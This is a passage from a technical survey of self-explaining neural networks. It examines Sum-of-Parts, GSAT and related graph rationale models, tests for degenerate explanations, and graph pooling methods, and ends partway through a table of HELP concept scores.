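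### Whether the masks reveal the answer

The group generator receives the whole photograph and starts as a copy of a strong classifier. Like a SCOUTER slot, it could therefore identify the class first and then select patches whose arrangement encodes that class, regardless of what the patches show. The explanation would then be degenerate.

To test for this, You and colleagues trained additional networks, called probes, to guess the class from the masks alone. A mask records which patches are in the group but not what those patches show. With 1,000 classes, random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

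| Type of probe | Sum-of-Parts (%) | SHAP (%) | FullGrad (%) | FRESH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.10 | 0.17 | 13.40 | 2.55 |
| Linear model | 2.62 | 0.15 | 2.95 | 3.61 |
| Vision transformer | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

You et al. conclude that Sum-of-Parts's masks don't leak the label, emphasising the first row, where the probe stayed exactly at chance. But the linear probe was right 2.62% of the time, about 26 times the chance rate, so the masks do contain some information about the class. A probe's failure is also weak evidence of no leak, because the vision transformer detected almost nothing in FullGrad's masks even though the convolutional network detected plenty.

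Some of this information may be harmless, since a probe can infer something about the class from a group that just follows the outline of a giraffe. And 2.62% is far too little to explain the network's 73% accuracy.

Freezing the backbone also helps. When a generator and predictor are trained together, they can develop a private code in which the position of the patches signals the answer. Here the backbone never trains on the masks, so it cannot learn such a code. The generator could still learn to pick patches that push the backbone towards a class for bad reasons, such as a texture the backbone is too sensitive to. The probes would miss this because the information would be in the patches, not in the shape of the mask.

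*Sum-of-Parts Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the network, in which patches could be partly present, with values between 0 and 1. A reader might ignore a patch at 5% brightness while the backbone still extracted information from it. That version was right 88.8% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 91.6% for its backbone. The current version uses only 0 and 1 to prevent this leakage, and it loses much more accuracy relative to its backbone. The faint patches may explain part of the difference, but other things must have changed too, because the FRESH baseline's accuracy also fell, from 85.6% to 46.3%.

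### Voids and clusters

You and your colleagues worked with cosmologists to see whether they could learn something from the groups. Light from distant galaxies bends as it passes matter, which slightly distorts the galaxies' apparent shapes. Astronomers can use the shapes of about 100 million galaxies to compute a weak lensing map, which shows how densely matter is spread across the sky. They want to use such maps to infer Ωₘ, the average density of matter in the universe, and σ₈, which describes how unevenly the matter is distributed. Neural networks can estimate both from simulated maps, but cosmologists don't know which structures in the maps the networks use.

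The two structures that matter most here are voids, which are large regions with less matter than average, and clusters, which are small, very dense spots. *The FIX Benchmark* (2024), which several of the same researchers helped write, counts a group as more interpretable if it is purely void or purely cluster. Weiqiu You and colleagues used a related score and found that Sum-of-Parts' groups matched these structures best, with 0.647 against 0.529 for FullGrad.

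The threshold for labeling a group a cluster was very low, however. A group counted as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels were over three standard deviations above the average density. A group in these maps has about 870 pixels, so 14 bright ones are enough. Clusters are tiny, which is a reason for a low threshold, but the output of a group with this label may be due to its other pixels.

The study's firmest result confirms an earlier one. *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* (Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) applied post-hoc gradient methods to a similar network and found that regions below the average density received between 69% and 86% of the attribution in maps without noise. Sum-of-Parts also relied more on voids than on clusters. It often based a whole prediction on voids, while clusters usually contributed only part of one. Because the two methods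 are so different, their agreement is some evidence for the result. But voids cover much more of the sky than clusters, and You and colleagues ask whether their greater weight is surprising.

The newer claims are less stable. The table gives the average weight of each structure in the two versions of the work.

| Structure | 2023 version, Ωₘ (%) | 2023 version, σ₈ (%) | 2025 version, Ωₘ (%) | 2025 version, σ₈ (%) |
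|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voids | 55.4 | 54.0 | 50.7 | 41.5 |
| Clusters | 8.8 | 14.8 | 34.0 | 28.5 |

In 2023, You and colleagues reported as a new finding that clusters matter more for σ₈ than for Ωₘ, and noted that this agreed with what cosmologists expect of rare, dense clusters. In the 2025 version, clusters matter more for Ωₘ. Both explanations can be exact because they describe different networks. But since the result reversed when the researchers redesigned the network, it is not yet a discovery about the universe.

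Noise may also change which regions matter most. When Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues added the noise found in real measurements, attribution shifted to the densest regions, which then received between 36% and 68% of it. In 2023, You and colleagues used maps without noise and left realistic noise to future work. Their explanation also describes Sum-of-Parts, which has a larger error than the backbone cosmologists wanted to understand, and that backbone may use the full map differently.

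### Showing a backbone mostly black pictures

Sum-of-Parts computes each group's output from a photograph that is 80% black. The group's contribution is exact for that picture, but it represents the evidence in the visible patches only if the black area has no effect of its own.

Jain and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. When they blacked out random patches of images given to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, its predictions shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton" because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the photograph missing, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original subject. Vision transformers did much better, and You and colleagues cite this in defence of their method.

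The defence is only partly convincing. Jain and colleagues got their best results by dropping the missing patches from the input to the transformer, which can process any number of patches. Blacking them out, as Sum-of-Parts does, left more of the bias in place. The cosmology backbone is a convolutional network, the type the bias affected most. You and colleagues argue that blank areas are less unnatural in a map of matter than in a photograph. This is plausible, since zero is the average density in such a map.

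Later work from the same laboratory shows that transformers can fail too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect brain tumours in scans. It correctly classified one whole scan as "tumour", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Across the dataset, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when it avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be. If Sum-of-Parts used this backbone, it would count the group containing the tumour as evidence of health, even though the group contributions would still add up exactly to its prediction.

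Sum-of-Parts meets the Guide Labs condition of nativeness but may not meet validity, because its backbone never trained on masked images. The selector does train on them and may learn to avoid groups that the backbone handles badly. Sridhar and colleagues also offer a remedy that takes little compute. They keep the model frozen and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that its prediction for a masked input agrees with its prediction for the full one. The correction reduced the bias on medical scans, text and tables without lowering accuracy. It should be easy to apply to Sum-of-Parts, because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing and the groups are all the same size.

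### What the groups leave unexplained

A group's contribution is a single number for about 39 patches, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. This follows from the argument for groups, since features that work only in combination have no separate contributions to report. But larger groups explain less. One group containing the whole photograph would restore the backbone's accuracy but explain nothing. The 20% limit is a compromise that You and colleagues chose, and the right size probably differs between a photograph of one beagle and one of a grocery shop.

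The explanation also doesn't show why the generator chose its groups, because the generator is almost as opaque as the backbone. A patch that the generator leaves out of every group cannot contribute to the prediction. A doctor could see that the network based its diagnosis on the left lung, but not why it left out a shadow on the right one.

Sum-of-Parts has to run the backbone up to 20 times, and the generator once, to make each prediction. Using five groups would cut this computation by about three quarters with little loss of accuracy. LIME and SHAP also need many runs, but only when someone asks for an explanation.

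## Graph networks that predict from a selected subgraph

Sum-of-Parts combines predictions from up to 20 groups and never retrains its backbone. Select-then-predict models are simpler. They pick one part of the input, pass only that part to a classifier, and train the selector and the classifier together. Researchers first built them for text and later for graphs.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In the graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as a code for the type of atom. Each layer updates every node's list using the lists of its neighbours, a step called message passing. After two layers, a node's list reflects the nodes up to two edges away. To classify the whole graph, the network adds up or averages the lists and predicts from the result.

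A self-explaining graph network usually divides this work between two such networks, an extractor e and a classifier g:

f(G) = g(e(G))

The extractor takes the whole graph G as input and scores its nodes or edges. The high-scoring ones form a subgraph, which is both the classifier's input and the explanation. Each node or edge is therefore either selected or left out, whereas some other graph networks sort every node into a cluster. For example, if the task is to predict whether a molecule dissolves in water, a good extractor might select a hydroxy group (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom), because molecules that contain one are often soluble.

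The design is attractive because the parts of the graph left out of the subgraph cannot affect the classifier directly. They can still affect which subgraph the extractor selects, which causes most of these models' problems.

### Selecting words from a review

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design for text. One network, the generator, selects words from a review, and another, the encoder, predicts the reviewer's rating from those words alone. The selected words are called a rationale. Nobody tells the generator which words to choose. Training minimises

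prediction error + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The last term favours phrases over scattered words. In a beer review, selecting the six adjacent words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" involves two switches, one at each end, while selecting six isolated words would involve twelve.

Lei and colleagues drew their data from about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. For about 1,000 reviews, they also had annotations of which aspect each sentence described. When the generator selected 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for an attention model and 38.3% for a linear classifier, each selecting 13% of the words. For palate, the figure was 80.2% for the generator and 65.3% for the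 attention model. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the method performed about as well as a model given the full text while mostly using no more than 30% of it.

These percentages measure plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues considered models of this kind faithful by construction, but faithfulness isn't guaranteed, because the generator and the encoder train together and could develop a private code. For example, the generator, which reads the whole review, could select a comma for a good beer and a full stop for a bad one. Sum-of-Parts reduces this risk by freezing its backbone.

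Yu and colleagues formalised this problem for text in 2019. To address it, they added another predictor that predicts the label from the words left out of the rationale. They trained the generator to make this predictor fail, so the generator had to put all the informative words into the rationale.

### How GSAT scores edges

*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) presented GSAT, one of the best-known graph versions. GSAT does not fix the size of the subgraph in advance, because the relevant parts of a molecule vary too much. A group that makes a molecule insoluble can be a single chlorine atom or a structure with ten carbon atoms, and a molecule can contain several such groups far apart.

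GSAT limits information instead of size. The extractor gives each edge a probability p between 0 and 1, computed from the numbers of the two nodes it joins. In each training step, GSAT keeps the edge with probability p and otherwise drops it, and the classifier predicts from what remains. Training minimises the classification error plus a weighted penalty, which adds up the following quantity over all edges:

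p × log(p/r) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The developer chooses r, which Miao and colleagues usually set to 0.7. The penalty for an edge is then 0 at p = 0.7, 0.12 at p = 0.9, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0. An edge that doesn't matter therefore tends to stay at p = 0.7, where its presence is random.

Suppose a molecule has 20 bonds and the classifier needs three of them. If p stays at 0.7 for all 20, the three are present together in 0.7³, or about 34%, of training steps. Raising p to 1 for those three adds 3 × 0.357 = 1.07 to the penalty, but the classifier then sees them at every step. The edges with p close to 1 are the explanation.

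GSAT restricts the classifier less than the basic design does, because an edge with a 0.7 probability of being kept still reaches the classifier in most training steps. GSAT also drops edges but not nodes, so a classifier could count a molecule's atoms regardless of which edges the explanation highlighted.

Miao and colleagues tested whether the scores picked out the parts known or believed to determine the label. The table gives the percent probability that a relevant part ranks above an irrelevant one, so random scores would get 50. The first three methods are post-hoc explainers for graph networks.

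| Explanation | Artificial graphs with a house or a ring | Molecules that may cause mutations | Digits as graphs of image regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 | 60.9 | 69.3 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 | 62.2 | 73.1 |
| GSAT | 98.7 | 99.6 | 83.4 |

GSAT did this without losing accuracy. It classified 96.2% of the digits correctly, against 95.7% for the same kind of graph network without it. The randomness mattered most to the explanations, which were worst when Miao and colleagues used p as a fixed weight instead of a probability.

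As in the SCOUTER comparison, the explainers were applied to a different network. If an ordinary graph network recognises mutagenic molecules by features other than the expected groups, an explainer that highlights those features may be right. But Miao and colleagues did find a fault in the post-hoc methods. On the molecules, PGExplainer and GraphMask gave good explanations after five to ten rounds of training and much worse ones later. Their training loss kept improving, so a user without known answers to check against couldn't tell when to stop training.

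Miao and colleagues also proved that if one subgraph pattern and the label determine each other, selecting that pattern is optimal for GSAT's information objective. In that case, selecting background features that happen to correlate with the label gains nothing. The condition is strict because it rules out a class with two different causes, such as molecules that are mutagenic for different reasons. The proof also doesn't rule out other selections that are equally good.

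### The green node and the violet node

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, show how bad those other selections can be. In their main example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the task is to predict whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, so their presence gives no information about the answer.

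A network can decide with perfect accuracy whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones and still give a degenerate explanation, one that hides the counting that produced the answer. In one example, each graph also contains one violet node and one green node. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier answers "more blue" when it receives the violet node and "not more blue" when it receives the green one. For a graph with 30 red and 45 blue nodes, the explanation is a single violet node.

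Training doesn't discourage this, because the loss contains only the classification error, which is zero here, and a penalty on the selection. GSAT can score nodes instead of edges, and with r = 0.3, the value Azzolin and colleagues used for this dataset, each selected node adds log(1/0.3), or about 1.2, to the penalty, while unselected nodes add nothing. Selecting all 45 blue nodes would be just as accurate but would raise the penalty to about 54. Selecting a single blue node would at least look sensible, but the loss would be the same as for the violet one.

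Azzolin and colleagues call a set of nodes an anchor set if it has one node for each class and all of them appear in every graph. The general theorem is that if an anchor set exists, some extractor and classifier reach the lowest possible loss while using only anchor nodes as explanations. The proof follows the example. The error is as low as possible because the classifier is always right and fully confident, and the penalty is as low as possible because one node is the smallest selection allowed.

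The theorem covers GSAT and four other designs, including SMGNN, which penalises the size of the selection directly. It assumes that the extractor gives only extreme scores and always selects something. An extension covers patterns of several nodes, which need not appear in every graph. Using the meaningless patterns gives a loss at least as low as using the true explanation, provided the patterns are no larger than that explanation.

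Swapping the green and violet nodes in both the extractor and the classifier gives another perfect network, so two equally good models can give the same explanation for opposite answers. The prediction does use the scores, which satisfies the Guide Labs condition of nativeness. But the network makes its real decision inside the extractor, which the explanation doesn't cover. The probes that You and colleagues applied to Sum-of-Parts test for a similar signal in the shape of a selection.

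### How often the tests catch a bad explanation

A developer who controls training can deliberately plant degenerate explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, and so hide a model's reliance on something like a protected attribute. Planted explanations also give researchers a supply of explanations known to be bad, which they had lacked. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) had already reported limitations in both the networks and the measures of their faithfulness. Researchers had usually checked those measures against human annotations or progressively randomised explanations.

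Azzolin and colleagues measured how many known-bad explanations each test rejected. Sufficiency tests change the graph outside the explanation, and necessity tests change the explanation. Each test was allowed up to 50 changes per graph. The ranges cover three designs, GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. DIR always keeps a fixed share of the graph.

| Test | Red and blue nodes (% rejected) | Digits (% rejected) | Molecules (% rejected) | Short texts (% rejected) |
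|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Remove the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Delete random edges outside it | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap the rest for that of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

A small graph with three red nodes, two blue nodes, one green and one violet shows why the numbers are low. The network predicts "not more blue", and its explanation is the green node.

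- Keeping only the green node leaves no red and no blue nodes. A tie counts as "not more blue", so the answer stays the same and the explanation passes.
- Deleting edges doesn't change the number of nodes of each colour.
- The swap uses another graph with the same label, which also doesn't have more blue nodes.
- Removing the green node leaves the classifier without its signal. The answer becomes uncertain, and the test concludes that the green node was necessary.

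The last result is correct because the classifier does need the green node, so Azzolin and colleagues consider tests of necessity useless for detecting this failure.

Their alternative, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation, removes a random selection of the other nodes and edges, and runs the whole network again. After many repetitions, it reports the largest change in the prediction. In the small graph, some repetitions will remove two red nodes but no blue ones, leaving one red and two blue. The prediction changes although the green node is still there, so the green node was not sufficient.

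EST missed about half of the bad explanations in the red-and-blue task, probably because random removal rarely reverses a large majority. With 80 red and 20 blue nodes, keeping each node with probability one half leaves about 40 red and 10 blue, so 50 attempts will almost never produce a blue majority. More attempts help when the two counts are closer. For GSAT on this task, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65% with more attempts, while the other tests levelled off at about 17% or didn't benefit.

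A test that rejected everything would also score well in this table, so Azzolin and colleagues built networks whose explanations contained all the relevant information. EST wrongly rejected between 1% and 7% of these, while the swapping test rejected between 35% and 93%, so the swapping test's 99% on digits and molecules is much less impressive.

Azzolin and colleagues also tested networks whose explanations a person would readily accept. The explanations highlighted a digit, but the networks also relied on two coloured patches in the corners. When the patches were given the colours of other digits, GSAT's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 3.4%. EST rejected 54% of GSAT's explanations, while deleting random edges led to only 16% being rejected.

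Like other removal tests, EST can reject a good explanation because the altered graph is unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider it worse to miss a bad explanation. EST also cannot detect irrelevant material in an explanation. An explanation that contains the whole graph always passes because nothing is left to remove.

### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

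The theorem shows that degenerate solutions exist, but training might never reach them. Azzolin and colleagues tested whether it does by training the three designs with their usual losses, using settings that encouraged short explanations.

| Data | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green and violet nodes |
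| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | Single atoms weakly related to the class |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | Single atoms weakly related to the class |
| Short texts | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and very common words |
| Short texts | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |
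| Short texts | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The entire text |

The outcome depends on the combination of network and data. For example, SMGNN highlighted the background of the digits but the emotional words in the texts. A user could not have predicted which to expect from the accuracy figures.

Some of the cases are artificial. Azzolin and colleagues added the green and violet nodes, and added one comma and one full stop to every text. They also reduced DIR's quota from 50% of the nodes to 1% for the coloured graphs, and from 60% to 10% for the texts. Developers would not normally choose such small quotas, although accuracy fell by only about two points in each case. The digits and molecules are better evidence because nobody added anything to them.

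The result for molecules seems to conflict with the 99.6% that Miao and colleagues reported for GSAT. But the two studies used different backbones, and Azzolin and colleagues scored atoms instead of bonds. The researchers also tested different things, since a network can rank the expected groups above everything else and still rely on more of the molecule than its explanation includes.

Known remedies reduce the risk but don't remove it. DIR's training resembles Yu and colleagues' remedy for text, yet it still produced degenerate explanations. Another proposal is for the selector and the classifier to share one encoder, which makes it harder for them to develop a private code. GSAT already does this, but its explanations for molecules often failed EST. Training the network to highlight what people highlight doesn't solve the problem either, as the coloured patches showed.

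Asking for longer explanations also has a drawback. Earlier work by Tai and colleagues found that explanations fill up with irrelevant edges when the pressure to be brief is too weak, and that developers who choose their settings by accuracy tend to apply too little pressure. Too much pressure encourages the model to encode the answer in a single node, so developers have to find a setting between the two.

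### What the smallest explanation leaves out

An explanation can also be too small without being degenerate. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose classifier correctly labels any graph it receives, which rules out private codes. They proved that GSAT and similar designs then reach their lowest loss exactly when each explanation is a smallest subgraph that leaves the prediction unchanged.

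A selected subgraph is sometimes an uninformative explanation. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has at least one edge, and another whether every node has an edge. Both answer yes for a triangle. A single edge with its two nodes also gets a yes from both, so they give the same explanation even though they apply different rules.

Explanations of negative answers can be worse. Suppose a graph has three nodes and only the first two are joined. The second classifier answers no because the third node is isolated, so a user would expect the explanation to show that node. But any of the three nodes, taken alone, is a graph with an isolated node. All three are therefore equally small explanations, and the network may show the first node, which is not isolated in the full graph.

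Such explanations can score zero for faithfulness under a common definition, which combines sufficiency and necessity so that a zero on either gives zero overall. If a graph has several edges, a single edge is sufficient for the answer "has an edge", but removing it doesn't change the answer because the others remain, so its necessity is zero. "Unfaithful" is a harsh word here because the edge, unlike the violet node, is a reason for the answer, though not the only one, as with the dog's head in the earlier example.

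The 2025 paper also shows that small explanations work well when the task is to detect whether a graph contains some pattern, such as a ring or a particular chemical group. The smallest explanation of a positive answer then guarantees that answer whatever else the graph contains. Many practical tasks have this form. For other tasks, an explanation that guarantees the answer may be too large to read. For example, to guarantee that every node has an edge, an explanation must include an edge for every node, so it grows with the graph. Finding such an explanation can also require checking every possible subgraph.

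The proposed remedy gives the network two channels. One is an ordinary select-then-predict network, and the other is a linear model that adds up the features of all the nodes, which lets it compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, for instance. A small network, designed to be readable as a logical rule, combines their outputs. The full model learns which channel to use during training.

| Task | Channel used | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without the subgraph channel (%) | Accuracy without the linear channel (%) |
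|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is more common | Linear | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| A ring and at least two red nodes | Both | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Which pattern is present | Subgraph | 93 | 34 | 93 |

These figures are for GSAT with the added channel. On the first task, the explanation becomes a readable inequality between two counts, which no small subgraph could express. Adding the channel to SMGNN also raised its accuracy on differently built colour graphs from 85% to 100%, but lowered it from 62% to 43% on one altered version of the pattern task. On five real datasets, the channel changed accuracy by at most about two points in either direction.

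The linear channel can represent a count directly, so the count doesn't need to be encoded in a violet node. This helps only if the rule is simple enough for a linear model. If the rule is more complicated and isn't a pattern, the subgraph channel still has to convey the answer.

### Explanations that change when the network runs again

When a network is given its own selected subgraph as a new input, it often doesn't select all of it again, as would be expected if the subgraph contained everything that mattered. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace this to message passing. The extractor scores an edge using the numbers computed for its two nodes, and those numbers depend on the surrounding edges. Weakening or removing the surrounding edges therefore changes the score, even though the network's parameters are the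 same.

In tests with known answers, the scores of important edges mostly stayed the same, while those of some unimportant edges changed a lot. Tai and colleagues propose that the network learns a stable signal marking some edges as important or unimportant, and that the other edges get whatever score their neighbourhood happens to produce.

To test this, they measured whether edges whose surroundings changed more also changed more themselves. With a mild penalty on size, this correlation was stronger for unimportant edges. As they increased the penalty, important edges became sensitive to their surroundings too, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81% at the highest setting. These results fit their account, but they are correlations from one network on one artificial dataset, and nobody has observed the signals directly.

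Their correction, Self-Denoising, runs the network twice and lowers the score of any edge that changed:

new score = first score × (1 − η × change), or zero if that is negative

The developer chooses η. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 both times, while another scores 0.9 and then 0.4. With η = 1, the first stays at 0.8 and the second drops to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the first now ranks higher.

Tai and colleagues tested this on four designs and four datasets. Agreement with the known answers improved in all 16 combinations, by up to 3.9 points, though several started above 98% and had little room to improve. Results on a measure of sufficiency were mixed. The method added 4–6% to computation, whereas a rival method that compares five separately trained networks adds about 400%. Combining the two methods worked better than the rival alone.

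The original prediction was not based on the corrected scores, so the explanation is now partly post-hoc. Tai and colleagues also briefly retrained the network's classifier and had the network predict again from the corrected scores, which restores the link between explanation and prediction. Accuracy then improved in all 16 cases.

Consistency is still a weak test of whether an explanation reflects how the network made its prediction. If the network from the red-and-blue example receives only the green node, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes, treats this as a tie, and selects the green node again.

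## Graph networks that sort nodes into clusters

A select-then-predict network keeps one part of a graph and drops the rest. Other graph networks keep every node but sort the nodes into a few clusters, then treat each cluster as a single node in a smaller graph. Researchers developed this step, called pooling, mainly for accuracy, because it lets information travel between distant parts of a graph in fewer steps. It also produces a grouping that people can inspect and, in some fields, compare with a known one. For example, chemists describe molecules by their functional groups, and neuroscientists divide the brain into modules of regions that work together.

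### How DiffPool pools a graph

Many of these designs follow DiffPool, which Rex Ying and colleagues introduced in 2018. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Pooling for Graph Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, describe it in two steps. First, one graph neural network computes a list of features for each node, which together form a table Z. Another computes a table S with one row per node and one column per cluster. A softmax makes each row add up to 1, so the row gives the node's share in each cluster. DiffPool then builds the smaller graph:

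new features = SᵀZ

new edges = SᵀAS

A is a table with a 1 for each pair of joined nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The first formula adds up the node features in each cluster, weighted by the shares, and the second does the same for the edges within and between clusters. Further layers run on the smaller graph before the network makes its prediction. The table S is this design's assignment.

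Suppose four nodes form a chain, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and each has one feature, with values 4, 2, −1 and −3. The table compares a sharp assignment with a uniform one. Edges inside a cluster count twice because A lists each edge in both directions.

| | Sharp S | Uniform S |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of nodes 1 and 2 in clusters A and B | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shares of nodes 3 and 4 in clusters A and B | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
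| New features of A and B | 6 and −4 | 1 and 1 |
| Edge weight inside A and inside B | 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Edge weight between A and B | 1 | 1.5 |

The sharp assignment gives a positive cluster and a negative cluster joined by one edge. The uniform assignment gives two identical clusters, each holding half of the graph's total of 2. The network can still predict from that total, as a network without clusters would, so its accuracy need not drop. The prediction still passes through S, but a reader learns nothing from S because it assigns every node equally to both clusters.

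DiffPool's training penalizes the entropy of each row, which measures how evenly a node's shares are spread. The entropy is 0.69 for shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0 for shares of 1 and 0. However, it is also 0 when all four nodes are in cluster A, which is just as uninformative as splitting every node evenly. Wang and Zheng (2024) warn of this outcome in *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs*, and their network, GIP, adds a penalty for unbalanced clusters. In the example, this penalty is 0.41 when every node is in cluster A, and 0 when the nodes divide evenly between the clusters.

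A uniform assignment also divides the nodes evenly, so GIP's balance penalty does not discourage it. GIP's other clustering penalty, for separating connected nodes, is 0.33 for the sharp assignment above and 0 for the uniform one, so the two penalties together favour the uninformative clusters. Only the classification error can push training away from them.

### Molecules and their toxic fragments

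DiffPool has particular difficulty with molecules because it tends to group nodes with similar features. Neighbouring atoms often have different features, and similar atoms may sit at opposite ends of the molecule. Noutahi, Beaini and colleagues designed LaPool to take the molecule's structure into account (*Towards Interpretable Sparse Graph Representation Learning with Laplacian Pooling*, 2019). It chooses as cluster centres the atoms that differ from their neighbours more than those neighbours differ from theirs. It then assigns the other atoms to centres with similar features, and can favour nearby centres. Like Sum-of-Parts, it computes the shares with sparsemax. The number of clusters can vary with the molecule.

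In pictures of several molecules, Noutahi and colleagues saw that DiffPool's assignments were more uniform than LaPool's. DiffPool's clusters were densely linked to one another, as in the right-hand column of the table above. DiffPool gave symmetric parts of a molecule the same assignment even when they were far apart, and it turned one disconnected graph into a fully connected one. LaPool's clusters looked more like chemical fragments, although in one molecule it spread a region without a centre over several clusters.

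These judgements are based on a handful of pictures. The average entropy of the assignments is easy to compute and would have measured how uniform they were across the whole dataset.

In another experiment, Noutahi and colleagues trained networks to detect three small rings associated with toxicity: epoxides, thioepoxides and aziridines. They then scored how well each network's explanation ranked the ring's atoms above the other atoms, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

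| Network | Score for ranking the toxic ring's atoms |
|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.876 |
| DiffPool | 0.799 |
| Graph U-Net (keeps some nodes and drops the others) | 0.879 |
| LaPool | 0.906 |

The scores don't test the clusters, because Noutahi and colleagues produced the explanations by applying integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, to the input atoms. A network with meaningless clusters could still score well. The network without clusters scored higher than DiffPool and only 0.03 lower than LaPool.

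The evidence that LaPool's pooling helps prediction is better. The task was to detect 55 structural warning signs of toxicity in about 17,000 molecules. LaPool's F1 score was 78.6%, compared with 48.6% for DiffPool and 31.8% without pooling. But pooling could improve the score by carrying information further across the molecule, even if a chemist wouldn't recognise the clusters.

### Measuring agreement with true communities

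Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *CommPOOL*, complained that some studies had shown pictures of learned clusters without checking numerically whether they matched the graph's real ones. They made that check with normalised mutual information, a standard measure of agreement between two groupings:

NMI = I(U, V) / √(H(U) × H(V))

U and V are the two groupings. H is the entropy of a grouping, the uncertainty about which group a random node belongs to. I is how much knowing a node's group in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. Identical groupings score 1, even if their groups have different names. Unrelated groupings score 0 in principle, but in small graphs they score somewhat higher by chance.

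Suppose the true groups in the four-node chain are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A network that finds {3, 4} and {1, 2} scores 1, and one that finds {1, 3} and {2, 4} scores 0. If the network finds {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the entropies of the true and found groupings are 0.693 and 0.562, and their shared information is 0.216. Misplacing one node out of four therefore lowers the score from 1 to 0.216 / √(0.693 × 0.562) = 0.35.

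Tang and colleagues generated 900 graphs, each with four communities of about six nodes. Nodes had more edges within their own community than to other communities. CommPOOL's clusters had an average normalized mutual information (NMI) of 0.952 with the true communities, and 79% of the graphs scored above 0.9. This is the only one of the molecule, community and brain studies in this section that measures how well clusters match a known structure.

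However, CommPOOL forms its clusters without using the class labels. It first trains a network to rebuild each graph's edges, then runs k-medoids, an ordinary clustering algorithm, on the resulting features. The score therefore shows that an ordinary method can recover communities from edges, as such methods are designed to do. Tang and colleagues did not score any other clustering, so it isn't clear whether a standard community-detection algorithm would have done as well. K-medoids also needs the number of clusters in advance. It could not have averaged 0.95 with many more or fewer than four clusters, so the number it received must have been close to the right one.

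Tang and colleagues tested whether the clusters matter to the prediction by choosing the cluster centres at random and assigning every other node to the most similar centre. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 70.3% on the artificial graphs and from 74.7% to 64.9% on a dataset of proteins. Good clusters clearly helped, but the drop was smaller than they had expected, and a network can reach most of its accuracy with poor clusters.

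### Concepts made of smaller concepts

HELP, a network from the University of Cambridge, is designed to give each cluster the same meaning across graphs. *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (Jürß, Magister and colleagues, 2023) applies k-means clustering to the node features of many graphs at once, and each resulting cluster is a concept. Within a graph, HELP merges neighbouring nodes that belong to the same concept but keeps separate occurrences apart. For example, a molecule with an NO₂ group at each end can become a smaller graph with two NO₂ nodes. HELP can repeat the process, building later concepts from earlier ones.

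Jürß and colleagues scored the concepts in two ways. *Completeness* is the accuracy of a decision tree that receives only the list of concepts in a graph. *Conformity* is the share of a concept's examples that belong to types making up at least a tenth of the concept. If a concept covers 100 pieces of molecules, of which 60 are NO₂ groups, 32 are another fragment and 8 are all different from one another, its conformity is 92%. They compared HELP with DiffPool, assigning each node to the cluster that holds its largest share, and with GCExplainer, a post-hoc method that clusters the features of an ordinary graph network.

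| Task | Source of the concepts | Network's accuracy (%) | Completeness (%) | Conformity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the molecule cause mutations? | HELP | 77.0 | 73.7 | 83.6 |
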